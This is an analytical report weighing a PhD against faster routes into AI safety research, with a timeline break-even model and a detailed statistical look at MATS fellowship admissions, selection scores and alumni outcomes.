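Supervisors in AI safety may already be scarce, and a reader of Gleave's essay worried that academics willing to supervise safety research were leaving for industry. The number of computing professors is also falling. According to the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey, tenure-track faculty in a fixed group of departments fell at every rank in 2025, by 6.6% among assistant professors and 5.4% among full professors. Of all responding departments, 90% lost at least one academic. The departments plan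 to hire more assistant professors next year.

A student can still learn from a supervisor in a neighbouring area, because methods carry over. Gleave and colleagues think students can usefully spend the first year or so on other people's ideas, including ideas unrelated to safety. But this early work may do nothing to reduce the risk, which affects the timing calculation below.

Universities also have much less computing power than AI companies, and academics may have no access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. The researcher who left the German programme called this a medium-sized problem. Academics can test an idea on a model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) and hope that a company will try it on a larger one. Interpretability, benchmarks and theory need less computing power, and small adjustments to a large model can be affordable. Even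 so, the same researcher regularly dropped ideas that seemed to need too much computing power. The shortage is therefore a good reason to avoid a doctorate on training frontier models, but not much of a reason to avoid one on theory.

A second disadvantage of distance from the companies is that academics may spend years on a problem that nobody has, whereas company staff hear about safety problems as they arise and can put a solution to use. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* claims, from impression rather than a count, that most papers achieve nothing outside academia. The claim applies least to fundamental research, which the author expects to be useful later, if at all.

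Doctoral students also tend to be unhappy. They work alone on hard problems and wait months for praise, and reviewers may then reject the paper. Gleave and colleagues agree that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but they suspect that independent researchers and staff at some safety non-profits fare no better, and they attribute the problem more to open-ended research than to universities. More structured jobs are often easier on people, so this is a serious objection to a doctorate for anyone at high risk of mental health problems.

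Some routes into safety research are quicker than a doctorate. An engineer can join a safety team directly, and a fellowship takes months. But these places are scarce, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* acknowledges that a middling doctoral programme can be easier to get into than a leading company or safety organisation. A doctorate may also offer several years of stable employment to someone who needs a visa.

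The essay argues that a safety-minded person could add more to the field by taking a doctoral place than by taking a job at a safety organisation. The organisation will hire someone else who cares about safety if it loses a candidate, while a university department may give the place to someone who doesn't. The argument holds only if the student goes on to do safety research.

An applicant loses little by trying for a job first, since they can still apply for a doctorate if rejected. Gleave and colleagues suggest applying for both at once and comparing the offers. They think a job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety, even for someone who would generally do better on the academic route.

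### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours no longer follows Leike's 2016 syllabus and now says that some technical jobs require a doctorate but many don't. It still treats a doctorate as almost the default for future research leads, and suggests that people who are unsure first try a project, an internship or a research assistant job.

The same guide advises readers not to give forecasts about AI much weight in the decision. It argues that the benefit of a path that suits someone probably outweighs the loss from starting a few years later. Students can do useful work during a doctorate, and new employees also spend their first years learning. If the outlook changes suddenly, a student can leave.

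That advice assumes that AI might transform society by the end of the 2030s. In May 2026 the organisation published *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, an interview with its co-founder, who takes much earlier dates seriously. Todd recommends taking a crash course, completing a portfolio project and applying widely, and says that many people could move into work on AI risk within months. He puts more weight than before on communications, policy and running organisations, which seldom require a doctorate in machine learning.

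Todd does not tell everyone to plan for the earliest date. A senior official may have the most influence now, while a new graduate may have more to offer later. The guide still includes the older advice on doctorates, so readers have to judge whether it still applies given the newer forecasts.

### How much better a doctorate has to make a researcher

Gleave and colleagues base their argument on when transformative AI will arrive. A five-year doctorate looks like a bad idea if it is five years away, but if it is ten years away, a graduate has about five years to lead research. But, as a reader pointed out, someone who says "within ten years" often means that there is an even chance by then, and AI could also arrive next year.

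A simple model allows for that uncertainty. Suppose the chance that human research still matters halves every *m* years, so that *m* is the median time left and the chance after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). Researchers start work after a five-year doctorate on Route A and after one year of preparation on Route B. On each route they then produce a constant amount per year, which counts only while human research still matters.

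Under this assumption, starting *s* years later at the same yearly output multiplies the total value of a researcher's work by 2^(−*s*/*m*). If a researcher who started today at B's rate would produce work worth 1 in total, route B, which starts after one year, is worth 2^(−1/*m*). Let *r* be A's yearly output after the doctorate as a multiple of B's. If the doctoral years count for nothing, route A starts after five years and is worth *r* × 2^(−5/*m*). The two routes are equal when *r* = 2^(4/*m*).

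With a median of four years, *r* is 2.0, so the doctorate has to double a person's yearly output to break even. With a median of 24 years, a 12% increase is enough.

Counting the doctoral years as worth nothing underrates most students. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job and mentions a paper that Collin Burns produced in his second year. If doctoral work counts at half of route B's rate, the five years add ½ × (1 − 2^(−5/*m*)) to route A. With a median of four years, route B is worth 0.841, the doctoral years 0.290, and the years after the doctorate 0.420 × *r*. The two routes then break even when *r* is (0.841 − 0.290) ÷ 0.420, or 1.31. With a median of 24 years, they break even when *r* is 1.04.

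| Median time left | Output needed if doctoral work counts for nothing | Output needed if it counts at half of B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0 times | 1.67 times |
| 4 years | 2.0 times | 1.31 times |
| 10 years | 1.32 times | 1.11 times |
| 24 years | 1.12 times | 1.04 times |

Forecasts from 2026 cover most of this range. Todd describes scenarios that run from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI systems will have automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. If the chance per year were constant from May 2026, the median would be about two years. A median of four years from now falls in 2030, just after Todd's fastest scenario, and a median of 24 years falls in 2050, well into his slowest. But these forecasts are about AI capabilities, and some human research on safety could still matter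 after AI research is automated, so the median in the model should probably be later than the forecast.

The advice that forecasts should not matter much therefore holds only in some cases, and the topic of the thesis matters most when time is short. If the student works on safety throughout, even with a four-year median the doctorate needs to raise the student's output by only 31%, and a good supervisor might well make that much difference. If the median is two years and the thesis is irrelevant to safety, the doctorate has to quadruple the student's output, which few people would expect.

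Lawsen did a cruder version of this calculation in January 2023. The community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive after January 2029, and a 91% chance that it had not arrived already. If work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective. Lawsen warned readers not to trust such forecasts much, since nobody can reliably predict when AGI will arrive.

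The model leaves out several things, some of which would raise the break-even and some of which would lower it. Assuming a constant yearly risk favours the doctorate, because it always leaves some chance of a very long career. If everyone knew that human research would stop mattering in exactly 24 years, route A would have 19 working years after the doctorate and route B 23, so the break-even would rise from 1.12 to 1.21. The break-even also depends on the length of the doctorate. With a four-year median, it is 2.2 instead of 2.0 for an American doctorate of 5.6 years, and 1.7 for a British doctorate of four years.

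Early work may also be worth more than late work. A reply to Lawsen argued that each additional person will make less difference as the field grows, and that some research has to wait for earlier results. If each year's delay makes work 10% less valuable, the break-even figures in the middle column rise to 3.0 for a four-year median and 1.7 for a 24-year median. For people with long timelines, this discount changes the answer more than most disagreements about the forecast would.

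Lawsen answered that researchers will know better what they are dealing with as AGI approaches, and that experienced leads will become more useful as more juniors need direction. He said that route B also begins with unproductive years because new engineers are learning too, whereas in the model they reach full output after one year. He also noted that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so students can leave if the forecasts shorten.

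The largest gap in the evidence is *r*, because nobody has measured how much more a given person produces with a doctorate than without one. A reader of Gleave's essay, making an argument, guessed that a threefold gain in quality was plausible because a few researchers do far better work than the rest. If that were right, the doctorate would be the better choice in every case in the table except where the median is two years and the thesis is irrelevant.

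### If AI systems do more of the research

The calculation treats a researcher's skills as equally valuable until they stop mattering, but AI is more likely to take over different parts of the job at different times. Todd judged in May 2026 that AI was very good at software engineering tasks lasting several hours but still a long way from doing most jobs.

He uses radiologists to explain why this can help workers. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that reads scans makes them perhaps 20% or 30% more productive without replacing them. Their employment in the US has gone up. Something similar happened to bank tellers for 20 years. Cash machines halved the staff each branch needed, but banks opened more branches because each was cheaper to run. Total teller employment fell only when smartphones let customers bank from home.

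In AI safety, software engineering is a large part of the contributor's job. If AI makes experiments easy to build, a team can run many more of them, and it matters more that someone can choose good experiments and notice when a result is wrong. On this view, automation raises the value of the judgement that a doctorate is meant to teach. Students might also learn this judgement faster, because they could test more ideas in a year.

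The comparison with radiology is limited, because much of a radiologist's work besides reading scans involves talking to patients and colleagues, while a doctoral student's work besides programming is mostly reading, writing and thinking about experiments, which AI systems may also learn to do. Todd thinks that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of about ten million researchers. Human judgement might then lose its value soon after programming does, so a student who started in 2026 could find that good judgement was scarce midway through the doctorate but no longer scarce by graduation.

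The main uncertainty is how long that middle period lasts. The case for doctoral training gets stronger if AI handles the engineering for a decade while people still choose the questions, and weaker if this lasts only a year or two. In the shorter scenario, someone who already has the judgement should use it now. The safest response for a student is to start choosing and defending research questions early in the doctorate.

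### Five careers

Catherine Olsson started a doctorate at New York University on computational models of human vision. She left to work on AI safety and got a job at OpenAI, then moved to Google Brain and later to Anthropic. Her case suggests that a doctorate begun in another subject can still lead into the field, but it doesn't show how much those years contributed.

Daniel Ziegler got into OpenAI after six weeks of study, whereas the Stanford doctorate he left might have taken six years. He believes many others could do the same, but few start with his training.

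Chris Olah has no degree. He left university to help defend an acquaintance against criminal charges he thought were unfair, did machine-learning research on his own and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. He now leads Anthropic's interpretability research. His career shows that someone can lead research without a doctorate, but his path is so unusual that it is a poor plan for anyone else.

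Adam Gleave finished his doctorate and runs FAR AI, a non-profit that does safety research. In the discussion under his essay, he recalled good colleagues, almost complete control over his time, and a supervisor who cared more about quality than about publications. He had savings, so the low pay did not trouble him much. He doubts he will ever again have time to go so deeply into one subject.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* recounts its writer's decision to leave a doctorate. Before starting, the writer planned to review the choice later and leave if it was not working. By the time of that review, the writer was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed that the research would have any effect. The essay reports that leaving "turned out great".

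All five careers went well, including the ones that involved quitting. This is partly a selection effect, because interviewers look for people with interesting jobs, and people who write about their own choices are usually content with them. If 100 students left their doctorates for AI safety and ten found jobs in it, a website that interviewed only those ten would publish the same kind of story as it would if 90 had succeeded.

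Accounts by people who stay are biased in the same way. A graduate who now runs an organisation can credit the doctorate, while someone who spent six years on a thesis and then left research has less reason to publish an essay. Another reader of Gleave's essay observed that doctoral students very often tell other people not to do a doctorate. This sample is also biased, since unhappy students may complain more, but it includes people whom the success stories miss.

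Successful people can also misjudge what caused their success. Ziegler, who has no doctorate, and Gleave, who has one, cannot know how they would have done on the other route. To compare the two routes fairly, someone would have to track everyone who started on each in a given year, including those who became hard to trace.

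## Who gets into research fellowships: application records

Unlike most career histories, admissions records include people who were rejected. These records can show whom a fellowship picks, and sometimes whether the people with the strongest applications later did the best work. The most detailed public records cover about 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026.

### From application to final project

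Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form, which takes one to two hours, and choose one or more tracks (broad areas of research). Those who pass then apply to streams, each consisting of one mentor or a few who share a research agenda. MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares this step to applying to doctoral supervisors. Some streams also set coding tests, writing tasks or interviews. MATS sends referees a form with questions, so they do not have to write a letter.

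MATS first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026. In 2024, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, applicants chose from a list of mentors, many of whom set their own written questions, some requiring answers of several hundred words.

Fellows work full-time, and how much freedom they have depends on the mentor. In autumn 2026, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the project. A biosecurity mentor lets the fellow choose one, offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns that he "will not debug code". Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas at the start, give fellows about a week to try some, and match them to projects in the second week.

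MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, twice the minimum that Gleave and his co-authors thought most people need. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who follows their progress and helps when a project stalls. Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through, and they present a poster at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for an extension of six to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply get one.

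The companies' programmes work in much the same way. Anthropic's fellows choose among projects pitched by mentors and aim to publish their work, usually as a paper. OpenAI expects its fellows to produce a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Neither fellowship is a way to study the company's unreleased systems. OpenAI gives fellows credits for its publicly available services but no internal access, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and services that anyone can buy.

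### Length, pay and entry requirements

| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | 4 months | Just under 5 months |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week in the US | Monthly, amount not announced |
| Computing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work | About $15,000 a month | Included, amount not announced |
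| Place | Berkeley or London, occasionally remote | Berkeley or London | Berkeley or remote |
| Formal requirements | Aged 18 or over | Strong Python; no doctorate, papers or machine-learning experience needed | Reference contacts; no particular credentials |
| Deadline | 6 September 2026 | 18 October 2026 for January | 3 May 2026 |

The terms in the first column come from MATS, and those in the last from OpenAI (2026), which describes its fellowship as a pilot. Anthropic publishes its computing budget but refers readers to the job advertisement for the stipend. Anthropic's weekly stipend is taken from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for its graduate students, and the Python requirement from USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). According to Scholars World, a listings site, OpenAI pays the same weekly stipend as Anthropic and up to $15,000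 a month for computing.

Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, 2.6 times what MATS pays, though MATS partly offsets the difference with free housing in Berkeley or London. Over the whole placement, a fellow would receive about $67,000 from Anthropic and $17,000 from MATS, partly because Anthropic's programme is longer.

MATS has been raising its computing budgets. Its summer 2026 fellows got $12,000 for the full 12 weeks, according to MATS, while a technical fellow in winter 2027 could spend more than that in a month. This reduces one advantage companies have over other places to do experiments.

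Anthropic also has two new fellowships, separate from the safety programme, with similar names but much higher pay, between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, fellows will test and improve Claude in their own subjects, and they need a doctorate or, for one of the fellowships, equivalent research experience.

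Formal requirements exclude very few people from the three safety fellowships, so selection depends almost entirely on assessors' judgments of merit. People without research experience usually gain some first in a shorter or part-time programme.

| Programme | Format | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Online, part-time | Take a course on AI safety, strategy or governance |
| ARENA | In London, four to five weeks | Learn the engineering skills that safety experiments need |
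| SPAR | Remote, part-time | Do a research project with a mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | Online, part-time | Join a small team on a project that its leader has proposed |

SPAR and AI Safety Camp are more like a fellowship than the courses are, because participants complete a piece of research and someone observes them doing it.

### How 2,203 applicants became 126 fellows

The summer 2026 records come from *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), an unsigned document dated 10 May 2026 and published on a general web-hosting service, not on MATS's own site. Whoever produced it had detailed internal data, and some of the notes read as if an AI coding assistant wrote them.

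MATS's own statements are consistent with the main result. MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants, and the summer figure in the analysis is 5.7%. A copy of MATS's summer page on Longterm Wiki lists a planned cohort of 120, close to the 126 offers in the records. No outside source confirms the more detailed findings, such as what predicted mentors' ratings.

The table follows MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

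| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, an interview or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

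A language model did the first screen and removed only 212 people. MATS's central scoring then cut 1,187 more, leaving 804 for mentors to review. Mentors passed over 615 of them. Of the applicants they ranked, 63 went on a waiting list and the rest received offers. Roughly one in six of those who reached mentor review received an offer.

Applicants who chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, received offers at the highest rate, 6.4%. The rate was 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so someone counted under theory may have received an offer for an empirical project.

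The commentary around these tables is less reliable than the tables. In the tables, theory applicants passed at a higher rate than empirical applicants at one stage and infrastructure applicants at none, but the commentary has both groups doing so at most stages. The table shows that 804 people reached mentor review and that mentors ranked 23.5% of them, while the commentary gives about 600 people and about 30%. The number of empirical applicants who reached mentor review also differs between tables, with 638 in one and 791 in others. The stage totals do add up, and this section uses the tabulated figures throughout.

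### The composite score

For the empirical track, a language model graded each application and MATS combined the grades into one number:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS multiplies research skills by a relevance factor before including them in the formula. The factor is 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

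One hypothetical applicant is a physicist who has published good research on fluid simulations. Her grades are 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

- Technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7.
- Her research is distant from AI safety, so research skills count as 3 × 0.60 = 1.8.
- Her composite is 0.50 × 1.8 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.30.

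If her research had been directly relevant, her composite score would have risen from below the average for empirical applicants at mentor review (about 2.46) to 2.90. Raising her machine-learning engineering grade by three points would add only 0.53. Under this formula, a scientist from another field probably gains more from one small AI safety project than from months of engineering practice, provided the grader accepts the project as relevant experience.

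Not all mentors wanted what the formula rewards. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors working on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight (keeping AI systems in check even if they are not trustworthy) favoured software engineering and soft skills. These patterns come from one cohort and could change in the next.

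### How well the score and the coding test predicted admission

The analysis measures how well a score predicts success using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Among all empirical applicants, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether a mentor would rank them. Much of that is circular, because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, so most people with low scores could not be ranked. Among applicants who reached mentor review, the AUC was 0.68. Mentors broadly agreed with the score but often overruled it.

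MATS also advanced a few applicants by other routes. Fourteen reached mentor review because of their coding test results, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 applicants with the lowest composite scores among those who advanced the normal way. The composite evidently missed some people mentors wanted, though 14 is too small a sample to estimate how many.

Another 14 people failed the composite stage, but eight of them were still ranked, mostly by Neel Nanda. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and runs his own selection process, which centres on a long work task. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says he wants the best applicants, "not just those who look good on paper". His choices cannot count as an independent check on the composite because he was looking for different things.

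Applicants in the three cohorts before summer 2026 took the same commercial programming test, CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and then with the ratings mentors gave fellows for their work.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
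| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People with high coding scores were clearly more likely to get in, but once in, they got no better ratings than anyone else. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding scores and ratings was about −0.09, plus or minus roughly 0.15. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together.

The first half of this result is unsurprising because the test was part of the selection process. The second half is why the analysis recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

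### How selection can hide a useful test

The ratings exist only for people who got in. A correlation weakens when it is measured only among people already selected for scoring high. This effect, called range restriction, can make a useful test look worthless.

Suppose nine people apply to a fellowship, one for each combination of coding skill and research judgement, each scored from 1 to 3. A person's later performance equals their coding score plus twice their judgement score. The fellowship admits everyone whose two scores add up to 5 or more. The table shows how each person would perform.

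| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Coding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement 3 | 7 | 8, admitted | 9, admitted |
| Judgement 2 | 5 | 6 | 7, admitted |
| Judgement 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Across all nine applicants, average performance rises with coding skill, from 5 in the first column to 6 in the second and 7 in the third, and the correlation between coding and performance is 0.45. Among the three who get in, the correlation is zero, because the two best coders average 8 and the weaker coder also scores 8. Anyone who got in with weaker coding needed excellent judgement to make up for it. Coding still predicts admission well, with an AUC of 0.83.

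The MATS figures do not show that coding is unimportant for the work, because they would look much the same if coding mattered a good deal and the selectors had already accounted for it.

The example gives some support for giving the test less weight, but not for dropping it. The correlation vanished because the fellowship gave coding more weight in admission than its effect on performance justified. If coding and judgement had counted equally in performance, as they did in admission, the better coders among the three would still have done slightly better. But in a programme that admits one applicant in 18, that advantage might be too small to detect among 70 fellows.

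A fellowship could settle the question by admitting some people without looking at their coding scores. Yale EA, a student group that runs an effective altruism fellowship, did something similar. After its interview rankings failed for two years to predict who became engaged, it admitted everyone it interviewed, which made it possible to check later how people it would normally have rejected turned out. This approach would cost a programme that houses and pays its fellows far more than it costs a student discussion group.

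### How much an application reveals

The rest of an application predicts mentors' ratings somewhat better than the coding test does. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores, education, skills and, where available, reviewers' marks to predict those ratings. Together, these explained 8% of the variance, or spread, in the ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The commentary puts the figure below 25% for all three cohorts, which is wrong for cohorts 8 and 9.

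Those percentages are probably too high to apply to future applicants. With only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, a formula with several inputs will fit some of the noise. There appear to be five inputs for cohort 7 and nine for each of the others. If so, random numbers would explain on average about 9% of the variance in cohort 7, 14% in cohort 8 and 17% in cohort 9. After a standard correction for this, the inputs explain none of the variance in cohort 7, about 23% in cohort 8 and 12% in cohort 9. Reviewers' marks were available only for cohorts 8 and 9, so most of the predictive power may come from human or rubric-based judgement of an applicant's research.

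Range restriction lowers these figures too, and so do flaws in the ratings. Mentors score fellows on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single common factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation. Mentors seem to form a general impression of a fellow that affects every score. The ratings also cluster, with half the fellows in cohort 9 scoring between 6.75 and 8.25 out of 10, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. Since each mentor sees only a few fellows, a 7 from a strict mentor may mean the same as an 8 from another.

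Applicants rejected near the cut-off can take some comfort, because the ranking there is probably a poor guide to who would have done better research.

A newer test, used for some streams in summer 2026, tries to measure judgement directly by having applicants assess a made-up research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top band and 12% of those in the bottom one. The marks had almost no correlation with the composite, so the test measures something the other grades do not. Nobody knows yet whether it predicts good research, because no mentor ratings existed for that cohort when the analysis appeared.

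Markers flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI. Their average mark was 64, the same as the top band's, but mentors ranked only three of them. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a task explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule.

### References and second attempts

Applicants could name up to two referees. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had dropped out early. Without them, the 7.2% rises to 8.9%.

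Part of the remaining gap must come from the experience behind the reference, since people usually get a referee at a safety organisation by working with them. Having such a referee predicted outcomes at mentor review with an AUC of only 0.57. It also only weakly predicts how fellows perform. In cohort 9, fellows with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. The reference did not improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for reviewers' marks.

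The same comparison in MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* illustrates how noisy these numbers are. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research scored 0.49 lower than the rest, a bigger difference than the one in favour of safety organisations, yet few people would conclude that a reference from a machine-learning professor is a bad sign.

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of the gap to the early stages and suggests that mentors saw little difference between the two groups, but its own figures suggest a larger difference. Among empirical applicants at mentor review, mentors ranked 25.9% of returners and 14.6% of first-timers, although the two groups had almost the same average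 composite.

People who came close the first time are more likely to try again, so the gap between repeat and first-time applicants does not measure how much a second attempt helps a given person. Some repeat applicants will also have done research or got to know the mentors' work between attempts. The gap does at least suggest that mentors do not hold an earlier rejection against applicants.

### Who applies

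Completed applications rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 (including seven duplicates) for summer 2026. Applicants' academic qualifications also rose for most of that period. Between cohorts 6 and 9, the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%, and the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%. The commentary in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the opposite trend.

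It may have relied on the summer 2026 column, where the share of applicants with doctorates drops to 8%. But the shares in that column add up to only 75%, compared with nearly 100% in earlier years. If the missing 25% all had doctorates, the true share would be 33%, which would be a rise, so the column cannot show that MATS now attracts people with fewer qualifications.

MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* includes only 1,373 of the 2,203 summer 2026 applicants in its gender comparison. Women made up 31% of this group, up from 24% in cohort 7. Offers went to 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men, a difference well within the margin of error, and women had the higher rate in cohorts 7 and 9. The group received 107 of the 126 offers, so the 830 applicants left out had a much lower success rate, about 2%. The comparison could change if more of them were women than men,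 or the reverse.

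## What becomes of fellows: alumni surveys and profile counts

Fellowship programmes survey their alumni to find out what they do next, and a few outsiders have looked up former fellows online. Both methods put the share who stay in AI safety at roughly four in five, but they can't show how many of those people would be working in the field without a fellowship.

### Two surveys of MATS alumni

In the 2024 report on MATS's first four cohorts, 78% of respondents worked on alignment. Fewer than half of the alumni answered, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

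When MATS also asked these alumni what difference the programme had made, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably", and we can't tell how many people chose each. One in ten thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

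About 30% of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. They may have been motivated enough to enter safety research without the programme, in which case MATS mostly identified them early. But they may also have been willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way into the field, so their answer doesn't show whether MATS changed their careers.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* breaks down 106 of them by cohort, but its figures on jobs are unusable. The percentages imply that 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most advanced models, so at least 81 must have been at both. It is hard to believe that three in four respondents were, even though a safety researcher at Anthropic could reasonably count twice. The most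 likely cause is a mistake in sorting the answers. The written summary also differs from the table, putting 50–80% or more at safety organisations when no cohort in the table is below 83%.

Even a better table would have come too early to show what many of these people went on to do. Thirty-three of the 106 were in the summer 2025 cohort, whose main programme was only just ending.

Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from staff. The commentary ranks connections and the résumé above skill, but skill was the most common single answer. The commentary's ranking is right only if résumé, connections and references count as one category, which has 75 mentions, though some people may have named all three. Alumni seem to value what they learned about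 as much as the credential and the contacts.

### A count of 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles in an attempt to avoid surveys. It covers 647 current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programmes. A third were from MATS. The rest came from programmes such as GovAI and ERA, which are mainly for research, and Talos and Tarbell, which focus on placing people in jobs.

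About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader asked how he defined AI safety work, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit", and he advises treating the figure as rough.

The figure matches the one in MATS's advertising. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni, out of 446 fellows so far, worked directly in AI safety or security. But both numbers could be too high for similar reasons, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A LinkedIn count doesn't depend on survey responses, but people who have left the field have less reason to list an old fellowship on their profile or answer its survey.

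### Repeated fellowships

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both. The share who go on to another is probably higher than 11.1%, because some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship and had not yet had the chance.

Clay was surprised that so many people did another fellowship, since he had chosen programmes that he believed could lead straight to a job. It didn't feel "enormously efficient" to him. When a programme accepts only one applicant in 18, giving a place to a former fellow leaves one fewer for newcomers.

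A reader replied that a fellowship funds a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. The pattern of moves partly supports this. Clay counted 29 links between MATS and three less advanced programmes: 13 with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. Of the 218 MATS fellows, 45 had done another fellowship. If each link is a different person, most of those 45 followed the usual progression from less advanced programmes to MATS. The true number of links is probably higher, because people often leave junior programmes off their profiles.

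Only 9.5% of fellows at ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, had done a fellowship before, while 20.2% did another afterwards, often at GovAI. ERA therefore seems to be an earlier career step than its reputation suggests.

Some repeat fellowships are harder to explain as career progression. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, Jazon Szabo already had a doctorate in alignment from King's College London and had completed two technical fellowships, LASR and MATS. His ERA project is about legitimacy and the threat of authoritarianism, so he may have wanted time to work on a different side of the subject. Other people come back because they could not find a job. Both cases look the same on LinkedIn, so Clay would have to ask people why they applied to separate useful second fellowships from wasteful ones.

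### How many fellows publish

Papers are easier to count than jobs because they are public, whether or not their authors answer surveys. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers 382 fellows from cohorts 5 to 9. Its labels, such as 8.0 and 8.1, appear to separate fellows who left after the main programme from those who stayed for the extension.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
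|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | |

The last row is lower mostly because cohort 9 had had only about six months to publish, while cohort 6 had had about two years. Cohort 8 had had even less time than cohort 9 when it was surveyed in 2025, and six of the 18 respondents in its extension group reported a publication. By the later count, 63% of that group had one, though the 18 respondents may not be typical of the group. Time does not explain all the differences between cohorts, since cohort 5 had longer to publish than cohorts 6 and 7 but published less.

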